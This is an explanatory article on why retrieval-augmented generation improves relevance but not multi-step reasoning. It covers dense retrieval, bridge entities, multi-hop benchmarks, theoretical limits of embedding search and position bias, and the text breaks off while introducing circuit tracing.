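# Why retrieval-augmented generation improves relevance without guaranteeing multi-step reasoning

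## What are retrieval-augmented generation and multi-step questions?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Before the model answers, a search component finds the best matches in a collection of documents and copies them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to make up for the weaknesses of parametric knowledge, which is what a model remembers from training. That knowledge is hard to extend or correct, and it comes without sources. A document collection is easier to inspect, and an operator can replace it with a newer one without retraining the model.

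Natural Questions is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, made from real Google searches. The better of the two RAG models in that paper gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of its questions, while T5-11B, a far larger model using parametric knowledge alone, reached 36.6% at best. Lewis and colleagues also asked people to compare 452 pairs of machine-written quiz-show clues, each with one clue written with retrieval and one without. The judges found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and the other version more factual in 7.1%.

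A typical Natural Questions answer is a short stretch of text in one Wikipedia article, so one good passage can be enough to answer the question. Answering a multi-step question, also called a multi-hop question, requires combining two or more facts, usually from different documents.

### The pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into short passages, and a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The encoder is meant to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, even if they have no words in common. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, put the article's title in front of each one, and used an encoder to turn each into a vector of 768 numbers.

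When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, give in this form:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $d$ is the passage's. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Karpukhin and colleagues used only the numerator, which gives the same value when every vector has length one.

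An older method, BM25, matches words instead of comparing vectors. It adds up a score for each question word that occurs in the passage, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for passage length, and it ignores word order. It handles paraphrase poorly. The question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" calls for a passage about the villain Sauron, but BM25 can't connect "bad guy" with "villain". On Natural Questions, the vector method put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, where annotators wrote each question with the passage in front of them and so reused its words, BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%.

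Whichever scoring method it uses, the system keeps the $k$ best passages. Lewis and colleagues set $k$ to 5 or 10 in training. The system adds these passages to the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. The standard pipeline searches only once, using the question itself as the query, which is called single-shot retrieval. In *SoK*, a survey of newer systems that search repeatedly, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) call the one-pass design brittle because its results depend entirely on that one query.

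### Hops and bridge entities

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) opens with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia article does not mention the country of manufacture. A reader has to learn that the company Mack Rides built it, and then find out that Mack Rides is in Germany.

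Each of those steps needs its own fact and is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Mack Rides is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next and that the question never names. Without that name, a single search tends to return the Lost Gravity article and miss the one on Mack Rides. The term "bridge entity" comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. Finding the date requires first working out that the person is Thom Yorke.

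The Lost Gravity question is a chain question, in which the output of one hop is the input of the next. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) represents such questions as graphs, with an arrow wherever a step depends critically on an earlier answer. One of its three-hop chains asks what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where people use the pound sterling. The arrows don't have to form a single line. Another question starts with two independent lookups, one for the company behind the word "McDonaldization" and one for the country that contains Horndean. The last step uses both answers to find when the first McDonald's opened in England.

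Comparison questions require facts that can be looked up independently. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" Neither lookup depends on the other and both names are in the question, so the evidence is comparatively easy to find. The remaining step is to compare the two birth dates. Some questions combine comparison with dependent lookups, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Answering that requires finding two bridge entities, the directors, before comparing their birth dates.

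Counting questions are harder to characterize because the number of facts they need may not be clear in advance. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a question about how many cyclists have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in a single year. To answer it, a reader must cross-check lists of events against lists of winners and keep track of the years. A single missing winner can make the total wrong, and the remaining passages may not show that anyone is missing.

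### Relevance, sufficiency and reasoning

People often praise RAG for giving a model "relevant" context. Joren and colleagues point out that "relevant" can describe anything from a passage that contains the answer to one that only shares the question's topic. It helps to distinguish three properties.

Relevance is a property of individual passages. A passage is relevant if it is about the question's subject. The Lost Gravity article is highly relevant to the Lost Gravity question, but it does not contain the answer.

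Joren and colleagues call a context, meaning a set of passages taken together, sufficient for a question if and only if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The definition does not mention the correct answer, so a context that contains an error can still be sufficient. However, the context must include the facts that link its information to the answer. For example, a context that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. Adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes it sufficient. For the Lost Gravity question, the article that names Mack Rides as the builder and a passage that places Mack Rides in Germany are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone.

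A model reasons when it derives the answer from the retrieved passages. A right answer is weak evidence that it did so, because the model may have known the answer from training, and on a yes/no question it has an even chance of guessing correctly. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A model can also have sufficient evidence and still get the answer wrong, which is a composition failure.

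Retrieval optimises relevance, and the training objective of Karpukhin and colleagues makes this concrete. Each training example consists of a question $q$, one relevant passage $p^+$ and several irrelevant passages $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$, and training lowers the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The loss falls as the relevant passage's score rises above the others. Each passage is scored separately, and no term in the loss rewards a pair of passages for completing each other. The choice of irrelevant passages makes matters slightly worse for multi-step questions. For each question, the best version of the system was trained to lower the score of a passage that shares most of the question's words but lacks the answer, as the Lost Gravity article does.

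The main tool for reasoning is chain-of-thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the prompting method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as an arithmetic problem about tennis balls with each step written out, and the model followed the same format on new problems. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples showed only the answer, the model gave 27. When they showed the steps, it wrote that 23 minus 20 leaves 3, added 6, and gave 9.

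When Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all, so the benefit seems to come from writing the intermediate results before the answer. In a multi-step question, the intermediate result is usually the bridge entity. A model that has written "Lost Gravity was built by Mack Rides" has also produced a good query for a second search, and methods that alternate search and reasoning use such sentences this way.

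A written chain of reasoning can be wrong even when the final answer is right. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct answers to math problems by hand and found two with faulty chains that had reached the right number by coincidence.

### The benchmarks and how they keep score

Most experiments on multi-step RAG use at least one of three benchmarks based on Wikipedia. Their creators labeled the passages that contain the needed facts, called gold passages, and added distractors, which resemble the evidence but don't help answer the question.

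HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote after reading a pair of linked or similar articles. In one setting, the system receives the 2 paragraphs used to write the question, shuffled with 8 distractors. In the other setting, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the test and development sets by hand and found that 42% required finding a bridge entity first, 27% were comparisons and about 6% needed only one paragraph.

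2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset by Ho and colleagues, has 192,606 questions. A program generated them from templates and from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object, so every question comes with the triples that lead to its answer. Some multi-step questions look like single lookups. For example, "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" requires two triples, one for his mother and one for her father.

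MuSiQue was designed to block shortcuts found in earlier datasets. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a system can answer without identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut. To prevent this, they combined existing single-hop questions into 24,814 questions of two to four hops, discarding pairs in which a trained model could answer the later hop without the earlier answer. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on its 2,417 answerable development questions, of which 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

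Gold passages may not be sufficient in the strict sense. Joren and colleagues had a language model rate a sample of 500 MuSiQue questions, and it judged the supplied paragraphs insufficient for 55.4% of them. This may be partly because Trivedi and colleagues encouraged the question writers to leave some inferences implicit, and partly because the rater made errors. It was 93% accurate on 115 hand-labelled cases, none of them from MuSiQue.

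The standard measure of search is recall, the share of the gold passages that the search returns. Khot and colleagues, for example, let each system collect up to 15 paragraphs and count how many of the gold ones are among them. On a two-hop question, a recall of 50% generally means that the system has only one of the two facts it needs and cannot derive the answer from its documents.

For answers, the two usual measures go back to *SQuAD* (2016), and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the accepted answers. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. With precision $P$, the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, and recall $R$, here the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced,

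$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the accepted answer is "monsoon trough" and the system outputs "movement of the monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0. Two of the output's four counted words are correct, so $P$ is 0.5. The output contains both words of the accepted answer, so $R$ is 1, and F1 is about 0.67.

Differences in wording like this one also lower people's scores. People scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on SQuAD, and 78.0 F1 on a sample of 125 MuSiQue questions. A system that scores in the seventies on MuSiQue is therefore close to human level by this measure.

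## Why does a single search miss evidence that later steps need?

Single-shot retrieval ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so the passage about the bridge entity often ranks low. Khot and colleagues note that the text needed for the second reasoning step may share neither words nor meaning with the query until the model has written the first step.

### The Lost Gravity question as a ranking

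The scores below are invented to illustrate the problem. One column compares each passage with the original question, "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The other compares it with a follow-up question, "In what country is Mack Rides?", which a reader could write only after learning that Mack Rides built Lost Gravity.

| Passage (illustrative) | Similarity to the original question | Similarity to the follow-up |
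|---|---|---|
| Lost Gravity, the roller coaster | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Another coaster with "Gravity" in its name | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| A list of roller coasters by country | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| How factories make roller coasters | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Country-of-origin labels on manufactured goods | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Mack Rides, the company | 0.43 | 0.86 |

With $k=5$, the search returns the first five rows and leaves out the sixth. Recall is 50%, and four of the five passages are distractors. The ranking is sound, since each distractor has more in common with the question than the Mack Rides passage does. The query lacks a name that appears in the top-ranked passage, which has not yet been read when the search runs.

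*BridgeRAG* (Bacellar, 2026) gives a similar example, a question about the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator. The question's wording is a better match for a passage about the 1984 film than for the passage it needs, which is about Maria Shriver, the wife of Arnold Schwarzenegger. The question contains neither name. Bacellar concludes that the second hop should score a candidate passage $c$ with $s(q,b,c)$, where $q$ is the question and $b$ is the bridge passage found in the first hop, rather than with $s(q,c)$, which compares $c$ only with the question.

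Real searches show the same pattern, though less starkly than the invented scores. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) examined two-hop questions for which a search had put the bridge passage in its top five, and checked whether searching with the question alone also put the other gold passage there. The search did so for 85.6% of the HotpotQA questions, 84.2% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 64.4% of the MuSiQue questions. None of the MuSiQue questions named the subject of the second passage. These collections held about 21,000 passages or fewer, roughly a thousandth of the Wikipedia collection that Karpukhin and colleagues searched, so a search of a full-sized collection would probably miss more.

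*StratRAG* (2026) tested a retriever that combined BM25 with vectors on 171 bridge questions. The average reciprocal rank of the first gold passage was 0.93, where 1 would mean that a gold passage always came first, but recall in the top two was only 0.67. Since one gold passage was nearly always at the top, the other must have reached the top two only about a third of the time.

### Why not return more passages?

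In the invented table, raising $k$ from 5 to 6 solves the problem, but a real collection may need a much larger $k$. Suppose the Mack Rides passage outscores 99.999% of the 21 million Wikipedia passages. About 210 passages would still rank above it, and at 100 words each they would put about 21,000 words into the prompt before the Mack Rides passage.

A larger $k$ raises recall, but recall can still fall well short of what is achievable. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured recall at cutoffs from 10 to 100 on three families of search benchmarks. It rose steadily but at 100 was still below what the stored document vectors could support. Khot and colleagues used the best $k$ up to 15 for their one-search baseline, and it still trailed interleaved retrieval by 11 to 21 points of recall. A larger $k$ also makes the prompt longer, so it takes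 more compute to process and contains more distractors.

Many systems avoid the long prompt by reranking. A fast search fetches many candidates, then a slower model reads each one alongside the query and keeps the best. *PAR2-RAG* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fetches 500 candidates and keeps 5. But a reranker given only the original question can make the same mistake as the search, as in the Terminator example, where it promotes the film.

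Showing the reranker the bridge passage too helps less than one might expect. In *BridgeRAG*, Bacellar found that it raised recall by 2.55 points on the 2WikiMultihopQA questions that compare two bridge entities, but by almost nothing on the dataset's other question types, and the gain on MuSiQue was not statistically significant. The candidates in that experiment came from searches that had already used the bridge passage to write their queries, so the result concerns only how to order passages after they have been retrieved. Retrieving the Mack Rides passage in the first place is harder.

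### Splitting the question in advance

Another fix is to have a language model break the question into simpler sub-questions and search once for each. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, show how this can fail. In one example, the question asks for the hometown of the author of a novel about the life of a male roe deer. The model split it into "Who wrote the novel about a male roe deer's life?" and "What was the home city of this author?" The first search found Felix Salten. The second query still said "this author" instead of his name, and the search returned a passage about J.K. Rowling, so the system answered Yate instead of Vienna.

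Zhu and colleagues call this failure "lost-in-retrieval". To measure it they drew 300 random questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA and compared the first two sub-questions by recall in the top two text chunks. They repeated the test with three chunk sizes. Recall for the second sub-question was lower by 18.29% on average. That figure looks like a relative drop, because the gaps in their detailed results run from 5.5 to 14.6 percentage points:

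| Recall in the top two (%) | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 55.52 | 57.50 | 54.67 |
| Second sub-question | 40.91 | 49.87 | 49.17 |
| Second sub-question, rewritten | 58.81 | 54.32 | 61.83 |

The last row is the best evidence for their explanation. Second sub-questions could be harder for many reasons, but recall recovers on all three datasets when their system, ChainRAG, replaces the pronoun in the second sub-question with the answer to the first. On two of the datasets, it exceeds recall for the first sub-question. Some of the gain may come from the stored links between sentences that ChainRAG also follows. But when Zhu and colleagues removed only the rewriting from the full system, both answer scores on MuSiQue fell by about 30%.

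Rewriting can also introduce errors. Zhu and colleagues checked 600 questions by hand and judged 89.3% of the splits reasonable, but the model filled in the missing name correctly only 79.3% of the time. On MuSiQue, questions with a reasonable split but a wrong name scored 39.75 F1, compared with 54.30 for questions with neither error.

The repair also requires searching in steps instead of all at once. The system can't write the query "What was the home city of Felix Salten?" until it has read the results of the first search. Li and colleagues make the same objection to plans in general, arguing that a list of queries written in advance can't adapt when the evidence changes what information the system needs.

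### Could one query vector reach both documents?

A better encoder might place the question's vector close to both gold passages, so that one search returns both. However, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a mathematical limit on when this is possible.

Their setting has $n$ documents, each with a vector of $d$ numbers and length one, and a search that returns the best $k$. They require that for every possible set of $k$ documents there is some query vector that returns exactly that set. They also require a margin $\gamma$: the lowest-scoring document in the set must beat every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$. Then

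$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof compares two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with query vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some document $i$ is only in $S$, and some document $j$ is only in $T$. The vector $u_S$ must score $i$ above $j$ by at least $2\gamma$, and $u_T$ must do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$. Since $v_i-v_j$ has length at most 2, the two query vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $d$, so at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of these balls fit. Each set needs its own ball, so this is also the maximum number of sets.

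The minimum vector length grows with the number of documents that must be retrieved together. With $\gamma=0.1$, $k=1{,}000$ and a billion documents, it is 6,177 numbers, while the largest vectors in research use have about 4,096. But a two-hop question needs only two passages. For $k=2$ and Wikipedia's 21 million passages, the minimum is 14 numbers, and the vectors of Karpukhin and colleagues have 768. So the theorem does not rule out finding the Lost Gravity and Mack Rides passages together.

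Later work has further weakened the pessimistic reading. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that vectors of $2k+1$ numbers, or 5 for pairs, are enough if no margin is required, although the resulting margin is too small to be useful. They also showed that the best margin possible at any vector size is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and that a size proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient to reach it. For $k=100$ the best margin is about 0.05, so no vector size can achieve the margin of 0.1 that Weller and colleagues assumed in their large-$k$ examples.

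Weller and colleagues also ran experiments, which are harder to dismiss. They built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents listing what people like, with 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X". Each query has two correct documents, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair from a set of 46 documents. The best single-vector models struggled to reach 20% recall in their top 100 results. BM25 came close to a perfect score, but its score dropped by more than 89% on a small version of the test that replaced the original words with synonyms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with all 46 documents in its prompt.

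Vector size alone cannot explain those failures, because Weller and colleagues could fit the 46-document version into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly. To find the cause, Wikum and colleagues kept the document vectors fixed and computed, for each test question, the query vector that best separated the gold documents from the rest. These ideal vectors reached recall above 95% on nearly all of the 20 datasets. With the same document vectors, trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed under 25%. Further training hardly carried over to new questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, one large encoder reached 0.98 recall on its training questions and 0.25 on the others.

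For the Lost Gravity question, this suggests that a point close to both passages probably exists. The encoder could put the question there only if it had already learned that Mack Rides built Lost Gravity, which is the fact the search was supposed to find. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task that a small network could solve perfectly but a broad class of training methods cannot learn in a feasible number of steps. They describe the construction as contrived, and their experiments do not rule out better encoders.

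Neither kind of result covers every search system. The theorem applies to systems that use one vector per text. It requires that a system be able to return every combination of texts without mistakes, and it doesn't identify which combinations a given encoder will fail on. It also doesn't address the dependency between hops. Even an encoder with unlimited dimensions would have to place a question that never mentions Mack Rides near the text about Mack Rides.

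### How many searches does a chain need?

*Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of searches needed to answer a question as a graph problem. Entities are points and facts are links between them, so "Alice likes pizza" and "pizza is an Italian food" form a path from Alice to Italian food. The true graph has $n$ points, and the model's parametric knowledge is a part of that graph. Answering a question means finding a path between two given points. In the basic version, a search names one point and returns one of its neighbours in the true graph, chosen at random.

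How many searches this takes depends less on how much the model knows than on whether its knowledge is connected. Blum and colleagues describe a graph made of two stars, each with a hub linked to half of all the entities. The model knows all these links and is missing only one, which joins an outer entity of one star to an outer entity of the other. Finding a path between random entities with a success rate of two in three takes a number of searches proportional to $n$, the number of entities, because searching one outer entity reveals nothing about where the missing link is.

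They then consider random graphs in which the model knows a random share of the links. If it knows fewer than one link per entity on average, the known links form only small, disconnected clusters, and finding a path among $n$ entities takes on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ searches. For a million entities, that is about a thousand searches, ignoring constants and logarithms. The path itself may be short, but the model needs many searches to find it among all the others.

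Once the model knows enough links, most of the islands merge into one large connected region. Suppose at least a share $\gamma$ of every entity's true neighbours lie in that region (this $\gamma$ is not the margin above). A search from the starting point then lands in the region with probability at least $\gamma$, so it takes at most $1/\gamma$ tries on average, as does a search from the end point. The model already knows a route between the two entities these searches find, so the total is at most $2/\gamma$ searches on average, or eight if $\gamma$ is a quarter, however large the graph.

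The thousand-search figure is not a forecast for real systems. Searches in Blum and colleagues' model return random neighbours, a limitation they acknowledge, whereas real search engines return passages that resemble the query. Links in their graph also have no labels, while the Lost Gravity article names the builder, so a reader can tell which link to follow next. Their problem specifies both ends of the path, but someone asking where Lost Gravity was made doesn't know the far end. Their finding about prior knowledge still applies to real systems. A model that already knows the right connecting facts needs fewer searches, and knowing many other facts may not help at all.

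### When one search is enough

One search is enough for a question that needs a single fact. *Fast or Better?* (2025) assigns no search to questions the model can already answer, one search to those that need a missing fact but no complex reasoning, and several to those where each search depends on what the model worked out from the last. Each extra search adds delay and computation, so running several for every question is wasteful.

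A single search can usually also find the evidence for a comparison when the question names both entities. In *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, Bacellar compared two queries for finding the second passage, the question itself and the bridge passage. Each was judged by the probability that it scores the gold passage above another candidate. On comparison questions, this probability was 0.65 higher with the question as the query. On questions such as "What nationality is the director of Film X?", it was about 0.11 higher with the bridge passage. Most of that advantage came from the one sentence that states the link, such as "Film X was directed by Person Y", and removing it cut performance by 8.6 to 14.1 points. In *StratRAG*, recall is likewise higher on comparisons (0.88) than on bridge questions (0.67), though it contains only 17 comparisons.

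A single search can also be enough if the model learned the remaining facts in training. If it learned that Mack Rides is in Germany, it needs only the Lost Gravity article. If it learned who built the ride, it can add the company's name to the query, but only if the system lets it rewrite the question before searching. On IIRC, a dataset of questions about linked Wikipedia pages, Khot and colleagues found that interleaving retrieval with reasoning improved GPT-3's retrieval recall but not its answers, probably because GPT-3 had already learned the relevant facts.

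Results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared their full system, which adds follow-up searches, with a version that runs only the searches planned in advance. When GPT-4.1 wrote the final answers to MuSiQue questions, the follow-ups raised accuracy from 53.9% to 61.5%. When the reasoning model o3 wrote them, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.9%. Without any documents, o3 answered 42.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 20.4%, so o3 may well have filled some of the gaps from memory.

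Relying on a model's memory instead of searching is risky. If each remembered link has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, both links in a two-link chain will be right only 64% of the time, and checking them takes more searches.

A question's wording is also an unreliable guide to how many searches it needs. The question of which of two films has the director who was born first looks like a simple comparison, but it doesn't name the directors, so finding their birth dates may take a second search.

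## Why can a model answer wrongly when the evidence is already in its prompt?

Suppose the search for the Lost Gravity question has returned both gold passages, so the prompt has all the evidence for the answer, "Germany". The model can still fail in at least four ways. It may overlook the Mack Rides passage. It may rely on a distractor and answer "the Netherlands", where the ride stands. It may answer from incorrect parametric knowledge. Or it may identify both facts but fail to connect them, and answer "Mack Rides". Researchers often can't tell the cause from the wrong answer alone, so they change the prompt in controlled ways or trace the computation inside the model.

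### How often it happens

To count these failures, Joren and colleagues first had to decide which prompts contained enough evidence. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, label each prompt using the question and the passages but not the correct answer. Its instructions were to list the questions that someone would have to settle along the way, answer them one by one, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The one worked example in the instructions asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passage names the British Railways Board as the publisher and gives its dates as 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1. A cruder method, checking whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the passages, matched human labels in 81% of cases, less often than Gemini did.

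They then compared how often four models from 2024 answered correctly with each kind of context:

| Correct answers (%) | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

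On MuSiQue, the three larger models were 22 to 34 percentage points more accurate when the context was sufficient, but even then they failed on 17% to 26% of the questions. Some of those failures were abstentions. On the 63 hand-labelled cases with sufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered wrongly in 3.2% and declined to answer in 11.1%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly in 14.3% and almost never declined. On the 52 cases with insufficient context, where the right response was to decline, Gemini still answered wrongly 40.4% of the time and GPT-4o 15.4%.

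Some errors in the "sufficient" columns are not composition failures. Gemini mislabels some prompts, and sometimes the passages support an answer that differs from the benchmark's. The second problem may partly explain why the larger models did worse on HotpotQA, where the passages came from a search, than on MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues found cases in which the model had the facts and failed to combine them, but they could not determine the cause of many errors. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) blame reasoning more heavily, attributing 73% to 84% of one system's errors to it.

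### Overlooked passages

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, in proportion to weights that the model computes. A passage that gets little weight has little influence on the answer. The weight depends partly on the passage's place in the prompt, an effect called position bias.

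*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tested whether position bias explains failures on two-hop questions. Each prompt held two gold documents and 16 distractors, divided into beginning, middle and tail blocks of six documents each. One test placed both gold documents in the same block, one to five places apart, and the other placed them in different blocks.

To distinguish overlooking a document from failing to combine two documents, Zhang and colleagues added what they call an attention instruction to some prompts. It said "The answer is in Document X and Document Y" and told the model to use those two as its main reference. When X and Y are the gold documents, the instruction tells the model where the evidence is. If accuracy then recovers, the model was able to combine the facts and had only overlooked one of them. When X and Y are distractors, the instruction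 tests how easily a false pointer misleads the model.

The experiments used five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was run both with and without its mode for reasoning at length before answering. The models answered 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about invented news events, which no model can answer from memory. One NeoQA question asks how much time passed between the start of an app's trial and the release of a report. The first article gives the app's launch date and says that six months of testing came before it, and the second gives the date of the report. The model has to subtract six months from the launch date to find when the trial started, then work out the time from there to the report.

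The distance between the two gold documents within a block hardly mattered, typically changing accuracy by less than 3 points. Which block they were in mattered much more on MuSiQue, where moving both from the first block to the last lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points. When one gold document was in a block the model used well and the other in a block it used badly, accuracy was about as low as when both were in the bad block. Zhang and colleagues first called this the "Weakest Link Law". In the published version they call it an "effect" and limit it to their arrangement of 18 documents in three blocks, although further experiments with three- and four-hop questions and with a 32-billion-parameter model were consistent with it.

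The drop is larger than independent misses would produce. Suppose a model uses a document at the beginning with probability 0.9 and one in the middle with probability 0.6, and answers correctly whenever it uses both. If the misses were independent, accuracy would be 0.81 with both documents at the beginning, 0.36 with both in the middle, and 0.54 with one in each. Accuracy with the documents split is instead about as low as with both in the worse block. This suggests that misses in that block tend to fall on the same questions, so putting a second document there lowers accuracy only slightly more.

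Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, reached a different conclusion about distance. They put zero to five distractors between the gold documents of MuSiQue questions, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B generally fell as the gap grew. But they kept the last gold document at the end of the prompt, so widening the gap also pushed the earlier ones towards the middle, where models tend to overlook them. Their design therefore can't separate the effect of distance from that of position, whereas Zhang and colleagues hold the block fixed, so the two results may be compatible.

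A correct attention instruction raised MuSiQue accuracy in the tail by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, and closed much of the gap between blocks. On NeoQA, both the gains and the position bias were smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognising the evidence is the main bottleneck. That holds for the part of the error that varies with position, but not for the rest. Even when given only the two gold documents, the models scored between 19.6% and 44.7% exact match on MuSiQue. Strict matching explains some of those misses, but position bias can't explain many of them when the prompt has only two documents.

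The instruction shows the model where the evidence is and also that exactly two documents matter. Naming one gold document and one distractor still often gave better results than no instruction. Naming two wrong documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue and roughly doubled response length, but did no harm on NeoQA.

Reasoning at length changed the results for Qwen3-8B. It used about five times as many tokens, but its accuracy varied little with position and false pointers had little effect. Zhang and colleagues report in their main text that it did as well with 16 distractors as with the gold documents alone, although their appendix shows some loss on MuSiQue. With only the gold documents in the prompt, reasoning at length raised accuracy slightly on MuSiQue, from 42.5% to 44.7%, and not at all on NeoQA. So for this one small model, the extra reasoning seems to help mostly with finding the evidence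 among distractors.

### Distractors that match the question

Besides position bias, long prompts have another problem. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) note in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that the irrelevant text in a longer context lowers performance. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Adding 16 distractors while keeping the gold documents at the beginning lowered Ministral-8B's score on MuSiQue by 7.7 points, and moving the gold documents to the middle lowered it by about 11 more.

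In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of distractors inside the model. They used circuit tracing, which traces which parts of a prompt contributed to an output and by what route. A transformer's computation is not linear, so it doesn't split neatly into contributions. Besides attention, each layer contains a small network called an MLP, in which thousands of numbers interact at once. To deal with this, they replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP's output using only a few active units at a time. They also froze the attention weights and scaling factors at their values from the original run.

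With those parts fixed, the computation is linear in the units' activity, so the score of an output token is a sum of contributions that can be traced from unit to unit back to the prompt. Adding up the contributions between each pair of token positions gives an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens at particular layers, and each arrow is weighted by how strongly one node influenced another.

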